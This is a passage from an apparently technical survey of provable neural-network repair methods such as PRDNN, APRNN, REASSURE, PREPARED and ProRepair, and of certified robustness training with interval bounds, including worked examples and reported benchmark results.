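The user must also choose how to measure the size of a change. A linear program can minimise either the sum of all the changes (the ℓ₁ norm) or the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm). In PRDNN's worked example, minimising the largest change gives w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = d = 0.68. The largest change falls from 1.133 to 0.68, but all three parameters change and the total rises from 1.733 to 1.96. APRNN combines the two norms and also counts changes in the outputs at the listed inputs.

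Each added point gives the linear program more constraints but no more unknown weights. The program can also include a keep set of inputs that the network already handles correctly, and Sotoudeh and Thakur included some of these in their repair sets. More points make a conflict between requirements more likely. Within one linear region, a decoupled network with k inputs can satisfy arbitrary requirements at no more than k + 1 points, because these determine a linear function. With one input the limit is two points, which is why three were enough to make PRDNN fail.

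A tool can run out of memory before it finds a repair. Tao and colleagues repaired two large image classifiers, ResNet152 with 60 million parameters and VGG19 with 144 million, on 50 images at a time. APRNN took between half an hour and an hour for each repair, while PRDNN ran out of memory. On smaller networks, neither tool was always faster. With 100 MNIST images, APRNN took 5 seconds and PRDNN 187 on one network, but on another APRNN took 372 seconds and PRDNN 15. The tools changed different layers in both cases, so the times reflect the choice of layer as well as the method.

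### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, which combines information from different patches by multiplying computed values. APRNN can't repair these attention layers. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur change only the final layer, which is linear. Each listed image then enters the linear program as a fixed vector, the output of the earlier layers.

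The linear program is still very large. The transformer ViT-B/16 distinguishes 1,000 labels, and 768 numbers enter its final layer, so the program has 769,000 unknowns in total and 999 inequalities for each image. With more than 700 images, the solver ran out of memory on a machine with 384 gigabytes.

Their tool, PRoViT, changes only the weights and biases of labels that occur in the repair set. For each image, the new score of the correct label has to exceed two things:

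- the new scores of the other labels in the repair set
- the highest score that the original network gave to any label for that image

Labels outside the repair set keep their old scores, so the second condition ensures that none of them can have the highest score. For 700 images from 14 labels, this reduced the program to 10,766 unknowns and 14 inequalities per image, and the running time from almost eight hours to 261 seconds.

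Any repair PRoViT finds guarantees the correct label for every image in the repair set, but PRoViT can fail to find a repair that exists. It requires the correct label's score to exceed the highest original score, even when that score belonged to another label in the repair set and lowering it might have been enough.

The saving also depends on having few labels. PRoViT repaired the transformer ViT-L/32 on 10,000 images from 20 labels in under an hour. On the same transformer, 2,000 images took 440 seconds with 4 labels and about 42 hours with 400, even though the 400-label run used a larger machine.

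Fine-tuning only the last layer until every listed image was correct took 53 seconds in the 400-label case. Nawas and colleagues count this as provable repair too, if it finishes. The linear program did less damage to accuracy on ordinary images, which fell by 0.1 points, compared with 5.7 points for fine-tuning. PRoViT can also combine the two by running one round of fine-tuning and then using the linear program on any images that are still misclassified.

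Last-layer repair works better on transformers than on some other networks. On ResNet152, the linear program still corrected every listed image, but ordinary accuracy fell by 11 points even with the smallest repair set tried, 2,000 images from 4 labels. Nawas and colleagues do not establish the reason for the difference.

### Constraints on gradients

Fixing activation patterns also lets us constrain a network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. Tao and Thakur do this with a tool called ProGrad in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). A control system, for instance, might need a limit on how sharply it reacts. Gradients also underlie attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an answer.

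Once the patterns are fixed, the gradient of an ordinary ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ is

Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁

The gradient is the earlier product without x. If W₁ is the only unknown matrix, the gradient is linear in the entries of W₁, so a linear program can include limits on the gradient along with the conditions that fix the activation patterns. In a large network, ProGrad can leave the early layers unchanged and treat the first edited layer as W₁.

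The original two-unit network, y = h₁ − 2h₂, has a slope of −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the slope there must be at least −0.5. Reducing the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.75 gives 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, and the unit stays on because 0.75 × 1.5 − 1 is positive. But the output at x = 1.5 rises from 0.5 to 1.25. A guarantee about the slope does not cover the output unless the linear program also constrains the output.

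Tao and Thakur also trained a small network to imitate a known curve whose slope at x always lies between −x and x. After ordinary training, 4.3% of the network's slopes were outside these limits. ProGrad removed all the violations in 10 seconds, but its guarantee covers only the 2,048 sampled values of x in the linear program, so the slope could still be outside the limits between them.

They then applied ProGrad to two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on the task of judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. For each model, they took 100 or 200 sentences that it misjudged but a larger model from the same family judged correctly. They computed the larger model's attributions with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual sentence. The method scores each token (a word or part of a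 word) by its contribution to the answer. The small model's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had to match the larger model's to within 0.05 with 100 sentences and 0.1 with 200.

ProGrad changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal values into scores for possible next tokens. It met every constraint in all four runs, in 9 to 32 minutes. Before the edit, 25% to 38% of the token scores were close enough. The best fine-tuning run reached 67%.

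The guarantee therefore covers only the attribution scores on the 100 or 200 listed sentences, as computed by a 25-step approximation in 16-bit arithmetic. It does not require the model to judge those sentences correctly, since the constraints apply to the attributions and not to the answers. On a separate set of sentences, the Llama model's accuracy stayed near 60%, not far above chance for a two-way choice, while the Qwen model's rose from 86% to 88%.

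## Extending the guarantee from points to regions

PRDNN's repair of the small network y = h₂ − h₁ corrected its outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but it made some of the outputs between those points worse. For positive x, the original network outputs −x up to x = 1 and −1 after that. The repaired network computes

y = −1.6x for x between 0 and 1

y = 0.533x − 1 for x above 1

At x = 1, where the original output was −1, the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. The specification required an output of at least −1 at both listed points, and the original network stayed at or above −1 everywhere between them. The repaired network's output falls below −1 between x = 0.625 and the jump.

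To prevent this, the specification has to cover the whole interval. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this polytope repair. The repair set consists of polytopes, such as line segments or polygons, and the network's output has to be correct at every point in them.

### Repairing an interval

Their example starts from the same original network and requires

−0.8 ≤ y ≤ −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5

The original network breaks this requirement at every x above 0.8. Its graph bends at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, so PRDNN splits the interval there. On each half, the graph is a straight line both before and after the repair, and a straight line stays within the limits if both of its ends do. With w₁, w₂ and d as before, the conditions are:

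−0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5w₁ ≤ −0.4 (x = 0.5)

−0.8 ≤ −1 − w₁ ≤ −0.4 (x = 1, from the left)

−0.8 ≤ −1 − w₁ + w₂ + d ≤ −0.4 (x = 1, from the right)

−0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + d ≤ −0.4 (x = 1.5)

The point x = 1 appears twice because a decoupled network's output can jump there. The first condition requires w₁ to be at least −0.2 and the second requires it to be at most −0.2, so w₁ = −0.2. The other two conditions then hold with w₂ = d = 0. Sotoudeh and Thakur omit w₂ and d from the third condition, which doesn't change the answer.

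The repair changes a single weight by 0.2. The output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5. It doesn't jump this time because the repair doesn't change the second unit.

### Why checking corners is enough

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Every point x of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners v₁, …, vₖ:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where the weights λᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1

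If the repaired network N′ is a linear function plus a constant on the polytope, its output at x is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. So if A·N′(vᵢ) ≤ b at every corner, then

A·N′(x) = λ₁A·N′(v₁) + … + λₖA·N′(vₖ) ≤ λ₁b + … + λₖb = b

A finite list of inequalities therefore covers infinitely many inputs. The argument fails if the network is not linear throughout the polytope. It can also fail if the specification permits either of two answers. Suppose a classifier may answer A or B, and its scores for A, B and C are (1, 0, 0.6) at one corner and (0, 1, 0.6) at another. Both corners are correct, but halfway between them the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) and the answer is C. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing one of the two advisories that φ₈ permits separately for each corner. The argument then covers the inside of a linear region only if the choice is the same at all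 its corners.

PRDNN cuts each polytope along the borders of the network's linear regions and puts the corners of all the pieces into its linear program. It can do this in advance because the activation channel, which determines the borders, never changes. This reduction from polytopes to points is exact, so, as with points, if the linear program has no solution, no repair to that layer of the value channel exists. But the reduction requires a piecewise-linear network, so PRDNN can't repair a tanh network on polytopes.

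The method takes little extra work for line segments. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew 100 lines, each from a clean image of a handwritten digit to a foggy version of the same image, with points in between showing intermediate amounts of fog. The network had to give the right digit at every point on each line. Cutting the lines at the borders took one second and produced 16,024 corners, about 160 per line. PRDNN found a repair in each of the two layers they tried.

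In more dimensions, the number of linear regions becomes an obstacle. The number is expected to grow roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units and a polytope with n dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 300 units would have 90,000 regions in a plane and 2.4 trillion in five dimensions. The program that Sotoudeh and Thakur use to find the regions handles only lines and planes, so to repair φ₈, which concerns five inputs, they chose ten planes that cut through its input region. The repair took 21 seconds, but a plane has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so an input drawn at random from the input region will almost certainly lie on none of them.

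### Making the network linear on a polytope

APRNN uses the corners of the polytope itself and changes the network so that the whole polytope lies in one linear region. This means it doesn't need a list of linear regions. Tao and colleagues call this method V-polytope repair, where V stands for vertex, or corner.

They also show what goes wrong without this step. For positive inputs, their network is the one from the three-point example, y = −0.5h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, where h₁ = max(x − 2, 0) and h₂ = max(0.5x, 0).

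Suppose y must lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. (The paper's specification also covers an interval of negative inputs.) A repair of only the two endpoints lowers the weight into h₂ to 0.366 and raises the output bias to −0.2. The output is then 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but it is 0.53 at x = 2, where the graph bends.

APRNN first moves the bend out of the interval by requiring each hidden unit to be in the same state, on or off, at both ends. The sum in a first-hidden-layer unit is linear in x, so if it is negative at both ends, it is negative throughout the interval. The first unit becomes max(0.75x − 2.25, 0), which stays off up to x = 3, and the weight into h₂ falls to one third. A second linear program then repairs the two ends by changing the output layer. On the interval, the repaired network computes y = 0.2x − 0.2, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

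In a deeper network, APRNN can repeat the first step layer by layer. Once the early layers are linear on the polytope, the sums in the next layer are linear there too, so the same argument applies. Because each step is a separate linear program, the method can change weights in several layers without multiplying unknowns together. However, the repaired network must be linear on the whole polytope. If the polytope is too large for this, the user has to cut it into smaller ones.

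Tao and colleagues tested APRNN on five foggy images of the digit 8. They rotated each image to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees and required the answer "8" on every weighted average of the seven versions, which together form a polytope. APRNN repaired a nine-layer network in 59 seconds. For PRDNN, they had to approximate the polytopes with 3,187 two-dimensional pieces. That repair took 64 minutes, and the resulting network still violated the full specification.

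Even APRNN's guarantee doesn't cover the angles between the rotated images used in the repair. It covers averages of those images, but the average of an upright 8 and an 8 rotated by 10 degrees looks like a double exposure, not like an 8 rotated by 5 degrees. Still, when Tao and colleagues tested the same five images in steps of one degree, they found that the repair had raised accuracy from 35.8% to 99.3%.

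### The number of corners

A polytope with seven corners is easy to handle, but specifications often use boxes, and a box with n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners:

| Inputs that vary | Corners of the box |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 16 | 65,536 |
| 784 (every pixel of an MNIST image) | 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶ |

No computer could list the corners in the last row. Cutting the box into simplices, which have only n + 1 corners each, doesn't help, because every corner of the box still belongs to at least one of them.

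In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested APRNN on MNIST images in which only some pixels vary. When fewer than 10 pixels varied, repair lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points. With 16 varying pixels, the average repair took more than three hours, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 points. Of the 20 repairs they attempted with 16 pixels, one had no solution and one ran out of memory.

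### Adding a patch to one linear region

Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the output in one region of the input space. Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li developed it in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. Their tool, REASSURE, finds the linear region that contains a faulty input and repairs the whole region.

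Their example has two inputs:

y = max(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, 0) + max(2x₁ − x₂, 0)

The output must lie between 0 and 2 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. Only the linear region where both units are on breaks this requirement. It has four corners:

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Original output | After adding 0.25 − 1.25x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.125 |

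The function in the last column, p(x) = 0.25 − 1.25x₁, is an affine patch, meaning a linear function plus a constant. It changes the output by at most 1 on this region. No patch can do better, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to 2. (Fu and Li print the patch −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ instead, but that lowers the output at the first corner to −0.3, which the specification forbids.)

REASSURE finds the patch with a linear program. Listing the region's corners would again be too slow in high dimensions, so the program uses the region's borders. Suppose the region consists of all x with Mx ≤ s, where each row of the inequality describes one border. By linear programming duality, c·x ≤ t holds throughout the region exactly when there are multipliers q ≥ 0 with qᵀM = c and qᵀs ≤ t, meaning that some weighted sum of the border inequalities implies this bound. The program can include the multipliers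 as unknowns, one per border, and a 784-dimensional box has only 1,568 borders. REASSURE still can't repair such a box in one step, because the box may contain an enormous number of linear regions, each with its own patch.

Adding p everywhere would change the output outside the region too. REASSURE therefore builds a support network g that equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it. For each border i, let tᵢ be positive inside the border, zero on it and negative outside. Then

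ramp(tᵢ) = max(γtᵢ + 1, 0) − max(γtᵢ, 0)

is 1 inside the border and 0 wherever tᵢ is at most −1/γ. The number γ sets how steeply it falls between the two. With k borders,

g = max(ramp(t₁) + … + ramp(tₖ) − (k − 1), 0)

which is 1 only if every ramp is 1, and 0 as soon as any ramp is 0. The final patch network combines the two parts:

h = max(p + Kg − K, 0) − max(−p + Kg − K, 0)

Here K is at least as large as |p| on all permitted inputs. Inside the region g = 1, so h = max(p, 0) − max(−p, 0) = p. Where g = 0, both maxima are 0, so h = 0. The repaired network outputs y + h. It is still an ordinary ReLU network, and its output has no jumps.

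The repair is only almost local because g falls from 1 to 0 across a narrow strip. The input (0.95, 0) lies just outside the faulty region, and its original output, 1.9, was correct. When γ = 10 and K = 1, this input has g = 0.5 and h = −0.4375, so the repair lowers its output to 1.4625, which is still permitted. At (0.9, 0), g is 0 and the output stays the same.

Fu and Li prove two things about these side effects, provided that γ is large enough:

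- The output does not change on any linear region that doesn't touch the patched one.
- A linear region that touches the patched one and met the specification before still meets it.

Their proof doesn't give a value of γ that is large enough, and they leave finding one to future work. A larger γ narrows the strip, but the output then has to change more steeply across it.

Fu and Li tested their method, REASSURE, on a collision-avoidance network with three inputs, a simplified variant of ACAS Xu. REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty linear regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN also repaired them all, but accuracy fell to 85.6%. To look for side effects, Fu and Li checked 79 linear regions that met the mirror image of the requirement that the repair enforced. REASSURE broke none of them, while PRDNN broke up to 8% when it changed the first hidden layer and up to 66%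 when it changed the last one.

The words "sound and complete" in the title need some qualification, because the theorems assume a single set of permitted outputs. Tao and colleagues point out that REASSURE can return an incorrect network without warning when different inputs have different requirements. This can happen if two listed points in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, if a faulty region overlaps two polytopes with different requirements, or on the border between two adjacent faulty regions.

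Patches can also make a network much larger, which is a further problem. In an MNIST network with 89,610 parameters, each patch adds 164,851 more before any simplification. Tao and colleagues patched 500 linear regions in a network with 150,210 parameters, which grew to 318 million and needed a minute to classify one image. Fu and Li reduce this overhead by removing borders that other borders make redundant. In the collision-avoidance network, this left about 3 of 125 borders per region, and each patch added only 66 parameters. They can also attach the patch to a later layer, where there are fewer values. The repair is then local in terms of that layer's values, but it may affect inputs that look quite different from the faulty one.

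### Comparison with a lookup table

If the aim is to correct chosen inputs and change nothing else, a lookup table is a much simpler solution. It stores each chosen input with its correct answer, and the system runs the network only if an input isn't in the table.

Tao and colleagues built a lookup table for points as a baseline, along with a version for polytopes. The polytope version runs a linear program on each new input to check whether it lies in a listed polytope, meaning that it is a weighted average of the polytope's corners. If it does, the stored answer replaces the network's. Both versions take almost no time to set up, are correct on the entire repair set by construction, and leave the network's answers on all other inputs unchanged.

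A table of corrected points is a useful baseline for judging repair methods because it shows that a guarantee on the repair set is easy to obtain. A more elaborate method has to offer something else. REASSURE covers the whole linear region around a listed point, whereas the table misses an image that differs from a listed one by a single pixel. REASSURE also avoids a sudden jump at the edge of the repaired region, which may matter in a control system. But in Tao and colleagues' tests, neither REASSURE nor the table corrected similar faulty inputs outside the repair set, and Ma and colleagues describe REASSURE as essentially a lookup table. PRDNN and APRNN do change the network's outputs on other inputs, which can be an advantage or a disadvantage.

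### Output bounds that depend on the new weights

To repair a network over large boxes, a method has to avoid enumerating corners or linear regions. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) does this with a form of bound propagation. Ordinary bound propagation requires known weights, but the paper's tool, PREPARED, writes the bounds in terms of the unknown new weights and uses a linear program to find weights for which the output bounds meet the specification.

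In the first layer that PREPARED edits, each input x lies between known limits l and u. For an unknown weight w, the product wx is largest at one end of this range, but which end depends on the sign of w. PREPARED therefore uses an upper limit v that satisfies both

v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw

Both conditions are linear in w. The program's solution may have a v above the true maximum, but v is still a valid upper limit. The lower limit must be at most both lw and uw.

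For a ReLU unit whose sum lies between a and b, the upper limit on the output must be at least the larger of b and 0. The lower limit is ca, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that PREPARED fixes in advance. This lower limit is exact with c = 1 if the unit is always on, and with c = 0 if it is sometimes off.

In later layers, the limits on the incoming values are unknown. An unknown weight would multiply an unknown limit, so PREPARED changes only the biases in those layers. It can also edit only the last few layers of a large network. Similar rules cover smooth activation functions such as tanh. The linear program's size is polynomial in the network's size, and a box with 784 inputs needs only two limits per input.

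But loose limits can make the repair much larger than necessary. In the earlier interval example, y = h₂ − h₁ must stay between −0.8 and −0.4. In the original network, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the calculated limits on y are −1.5 and 0, although its true range is −1 to −0.5.

The permitted range is only 0.4 wide, so the program has to shrink the weights until the limits fit. With c = 1 for the first unit and c = 0 for the second, the repair with the smallest total change makes three edits:

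- The weight into h₁ falls from 1 to 0.4.
- The weight into h₂ falls from 1 to 0.667.
- The output bias falls from 0 to −0.2.

These changes total 1.133, compared with 0.2 for PRDNN. The repaired network is correct on the interval, but the second unit is now off throughout it. Because the limits are loose, the linear program may have no solution even when a repair exists.

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 verification competition that violated at least one of their specified properties. In 423 problems, the task was to make the network satisfy one violated property within 10 minutes. In another 66, it was to make the network satisfy all its properties within an hour. Since no efficient method existed for the general problem, they built two baselines by combining a verifier with an earlier editing method, either APRNN or DL2, which adds a penalty for violations during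 training.

| Method | One property (of 423) | All properties (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 423 | 62 |
| Verifier with DL2 | 185 | 45 |
| Verifier with APRNN | 117 | 48 |

PREPARED solved each single-property problem within 45 seconds. Its lead was smaller when a network had to satisfy all its properties at once.

### Repairing the early layers and splitting the region

Ma and colleagues' tool, ProRepair, finds new weights by gradient descent and uses a verifier to prove that they work. It divides the network into early layers, which turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and late layers, which turn the features into an answer. ProRepair changes only the early layers, so that a faulty input produces features that the late layers already handle correctly.

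The set of all features that lead to a permitted answer is called the preimage. Computing it exactly is impractical, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it, called a proxy box:

1. Centre a box on the features that the faulty input produces now.
2. Use bound propagation to test whether every point in the box leads to a permitted answer.
3. If not, move the centre to the point in the box that looks best according to the bounds, and test again.

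Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers until the input's features are within the box's radius of the centre. This puts them inside the box, so the answer is provably correct.

To repair a whole region, ProRepair alternates between correcting single inputs and splitting the region. It uses bound propagation to find the input likely to violate the specification most. If running the network confirms the violation, ProRepair corrects that input, which often corrects its neighbours too. It then tries to verify the region again. If this fails, it cuts the region in half and continues with both halves, since bounds are tighter on smaller regions. It splits along the input dimension with the largest product of range width and estimated effect on the output.

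The process ends when the verifier has proved every piece or when there are more than 10,000 pieces. The guarantee comes entirely from the final proof, so gradient descent doesn't need to provide one. However, ProRepair doesn't guarantee that the change is as small as possible and, like fine-tuning, it can't prove that no repair exists.

Ma and colleagues first applied ProRepair to 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate one of the standard safety properties. It repaired all 36, in at most 21 seconds each, after dividing the input region into between 22 and 445 pieces. When they chose splits by width alone, it repaired 34. APRNN repaired only 8, even though they had cut the region into more than 500 pieces for it. However, the comparison depends on how the region is cut. APRNN failed on N₂,₉, for example, but Tao and colleagues had repaired that network for this property and four others after dividing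 the input space into 27,600 simplices.

ProRepair's advantage is clearer in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10 colour photographs, APRNN could handle boxes with up to 9 varying inputs. ProRepair succeeded in at least 48 of 50 attempts at every size tested from 20 to 120 inputs, and in 41 of 50 with 140 or 160. Each repair took about two seconds or less. Most of the failures probably occurred because the verifier can't always prove that a correct region is correct, however often ProRepair splits it. Ma and colleagues found that stronger verifiers allowed repairs in higher dimensions.

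They also let all 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary, each by at most 0.001, and 49 of 50 repairs succeeded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring shades in a standard image with 256 shades of grey. The box then contains infinitely many inputs, but the original is the only one that could be stored in that format.

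## Training with certificates around every example

PREPARED and ProRepair correct a trained network on specified regions. Certified training uses regions while the network is still learning. It places a small box around every training example and uses gradient descent to look for weights that give the right answer throughout each box. It turns this goal into a penalty and tries to minimize the average penalty, whereas exact region repair treats correctness on its regions as a condition that the weights must meet.

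For an example x with correct class y, the largest change that the box allows in any coordinate is its radius, ε. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss in the box:

max over x′ in the box of loss(N(x′), y)

Finding this maximum is as hard as exact verification, so certified training minimises an upper bound on it.

### Interval bounds through one small layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the layer-by-layer method from the earlier two-unit example, is the simplest way to get such a bound. Suppose the values entering a layer have centre c and can vary by r in either direction. With weights W and biases b, the layer's sums then have

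centre Wc + b

radius |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The ReLU then acts on the lower and upper limits separately.

Take the input (1, 1) with ε = 0.2 and two hidden units without biases:

h₁ = max(2x₁ − x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Let the margin, the correct class's score minus the other class's, be m = h₁ − 2h₂. At (1, 1) the margin is 1, so the answer is right. IBP gives these limits for the box:

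- The first sum has centre 1 and radius 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.6.
- The second sum has centre 0 and radius 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
- The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.4.

The true minimum is 0.4, so the network is right on the whole box and IBP fails to prove it.

The loss uses the lower limit m̲ⱼ on the margin over each wrong class j:

L_IBP = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−m̲ⱼ))

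With one wrong class and m̲ = −0.4, this is 0.91. The ordinary loss at (1, 1) is 0.31, and the true worst loss in the box is 0.51.

Gradient descent now changes the weights to raise the lower limit. If the second unit has weights p > 0 and q < 0, the upper limit on its sum is 1.2p + 0.8q. A step from (1, −1) to (0.76, −1.16) lowers that limit to −0.016. The unit is then off throughout the box and the margin is at least 0.4, so the calculation is now a certificate. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, describes switching units off as a systematic effect of IBP training. Switching units off makes the bounds more precise but leaves the network fewer units to tell the classes apart.

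### The paradox of loose bounds

A tighter method would have certified the original weights. CROWN, for example, replaces h₂ with a straight line that lies above it on the whole box, 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2. Then

m ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ − 2(0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2) = x₁ − 0.4 ≥ 0.4

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed that using CROWN for training as well tends to produce fewer certificates than training with looser bounds, even though CROWN wouldn't penalise a network that is already correct. They trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound at a radius of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training with IBP, the loosest bound, led to certificates for 86.8% of images, compared with 70.2% for CROWN, the tightest.

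They also proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse with a perfect optimiser, so the trouble must come from gradient descent. One cause they identify is that some tight bounds are discontinuous. CROWN needs a line below each ReLU as well, and it chooses either 0 or the sum z, depending on which end of z's range is further from zero. If z runs from −1 to u, the lower limit is 0 while u is at most 1 and drops to −1 once u exceeds 1. The gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it. The other cause is sensitivity, meaning that the loss responds to small weight changes in a strongly nonlinear way. IBP has neither problem. The explanation fits their experiments well, but it is hard to test one cause at a time because changes that improved one property of a bound often made another worse.

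De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, cites work from 2025 aimed at making tight bounds easier to train with. The leading methods for ReLU networks still use IBP.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Adversarial training searches each box for an input with a high loss, usually by repeatedly taking small steps to increase the loss, and trains on the input it finds. Another input in the box may have a higher loss, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss.

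Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show a trade-off between accuracy and certification at a radius of 2/255, which is two steps on the usual scale of 256 shades. Ordinary training classified 91.3% of the test photographs correctly. Adversarial training classified 88.7% correctly and withstood strong attacks on 72.4%, but the verifier, given 1,000 seconds for each photograph, certified none of the first ten. Training with IBP allowed 56.0% of the photographs to be certified, but ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5%.

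Newer methods combine the two. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the losses:

L = (1 − α)L_attack + αL_IBP

In the small example, before the weights change, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.71, halfway between 0.51 and 0.91. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed an α of only 0.01 and reached 78.8% accuracy with 64.4% certified. At 8/255 they used 0.5. A related method, SABR, applies IBP to a much smaller box around the input the attack found.

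Reducing α generally raises ordinary accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy up to a point, after which certificates become rare. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, saw this pattern on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound, so a low value does not certify an example. A powerful verifier has to supply the proof after training. For the MTL-IBP network just described, IBP alone certified 0.6% of the test photographs, while a verifier that also splits cases certified 64.4%. Some problems are still too hard for every current verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifier in the 2026 verification competition proved 27 of the 60 hard problems from this kind of training, found counterexamples for 11, and left 22 undecided.

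### What a certificate covers

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer stays correct throughout the box. Melis and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 divides the 10,000 test photographs as follows:

| Result | Share of photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a certificate | 65.1 |
| Correct, no successful attack, no certificate | 3.3 |
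| Correct, but an attack within the box changes the answer | 10.8 |
| Wrong without any attack | 20.8 |

Each certificate covers only the box around one photograph. The verifier must be run again for each new photograph, and it may fail to produce a certificate. When the network is in use, nobody knows the correct label, so the verifier can prove only that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box, and that answer may be wrong.

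The training method produces a network for which certificates on new inputs are common, but it does not guarantee any particular rate of success. It minimises an average, which can be low even when some of the training examples lack certificates.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives recent test results for ReLU networks.

| Images and radius | Reported by | Accuracy (%) | Certified (%) |
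|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | De Palma | 81.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | De Palma | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1 | 28.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | De Palma | 43.9 | 27.6 |

De Palma's figures are averages over six training runs. De Palma and Melis and colleagues both use a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, while Melis and colleagues train it to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on attacked inputs. Both methods also keep IBP in the loss.

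Tuning an existing method can matter as much as designing a new one. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for better settings for existing methods. Their MTL-IBP network reached 30.7% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, higher than either result in the table, with an ordinary accuracy of 39.8%.

Since 2021, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen much more at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, IBP training certified 52.9% of test images in 2021, and the best figure is now about 12 points higher. At 8/255 it certified 35.0%, and the best result for a ReLU network has risen by less than a point since. An older network called SortNet certifies 40.4% at 8/255. Its architecture guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input.

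Certificates are much rarer on larger problems. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, De Palma's network classified 28.6% correctly and was certified on 14.1% at a radius of 1/255.

### From training examples to new ones

These benchmarks report certified accuracy on test images but not on training images, so the evidence on how well certificates generalize from training to test images is indirect.

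Some of it comes from overfitting, in which a network can become robust on its training examples while its robustness on new ones stalls or declines. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) found that adversarially trained networks that had overfitted in this way received fewer certificates on CIFAR-10 than networks whose training had stopped earlier. Mao and colleagues found that certified training, with the settings in earlier papers, often produced strong overfitting too. They countered it by penalising large weights more heavily, until performance on training and test images roughly matched. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a small penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.5% to 56.0%, but a penalty five times larger lowered it to 54.1%.

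Training against a quick one-step attack can fail more abruptly. The network learns to resist that attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and Durand (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, showed that a certified training method can prevent this when tuned for the purpose.

Published test figures are also somewhat inflated, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, as De Palma did. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255, every method then had a worse trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy on the test images. The certificates remain valid, but the share of new photographs that would receive one is probably lower than the published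 figures.

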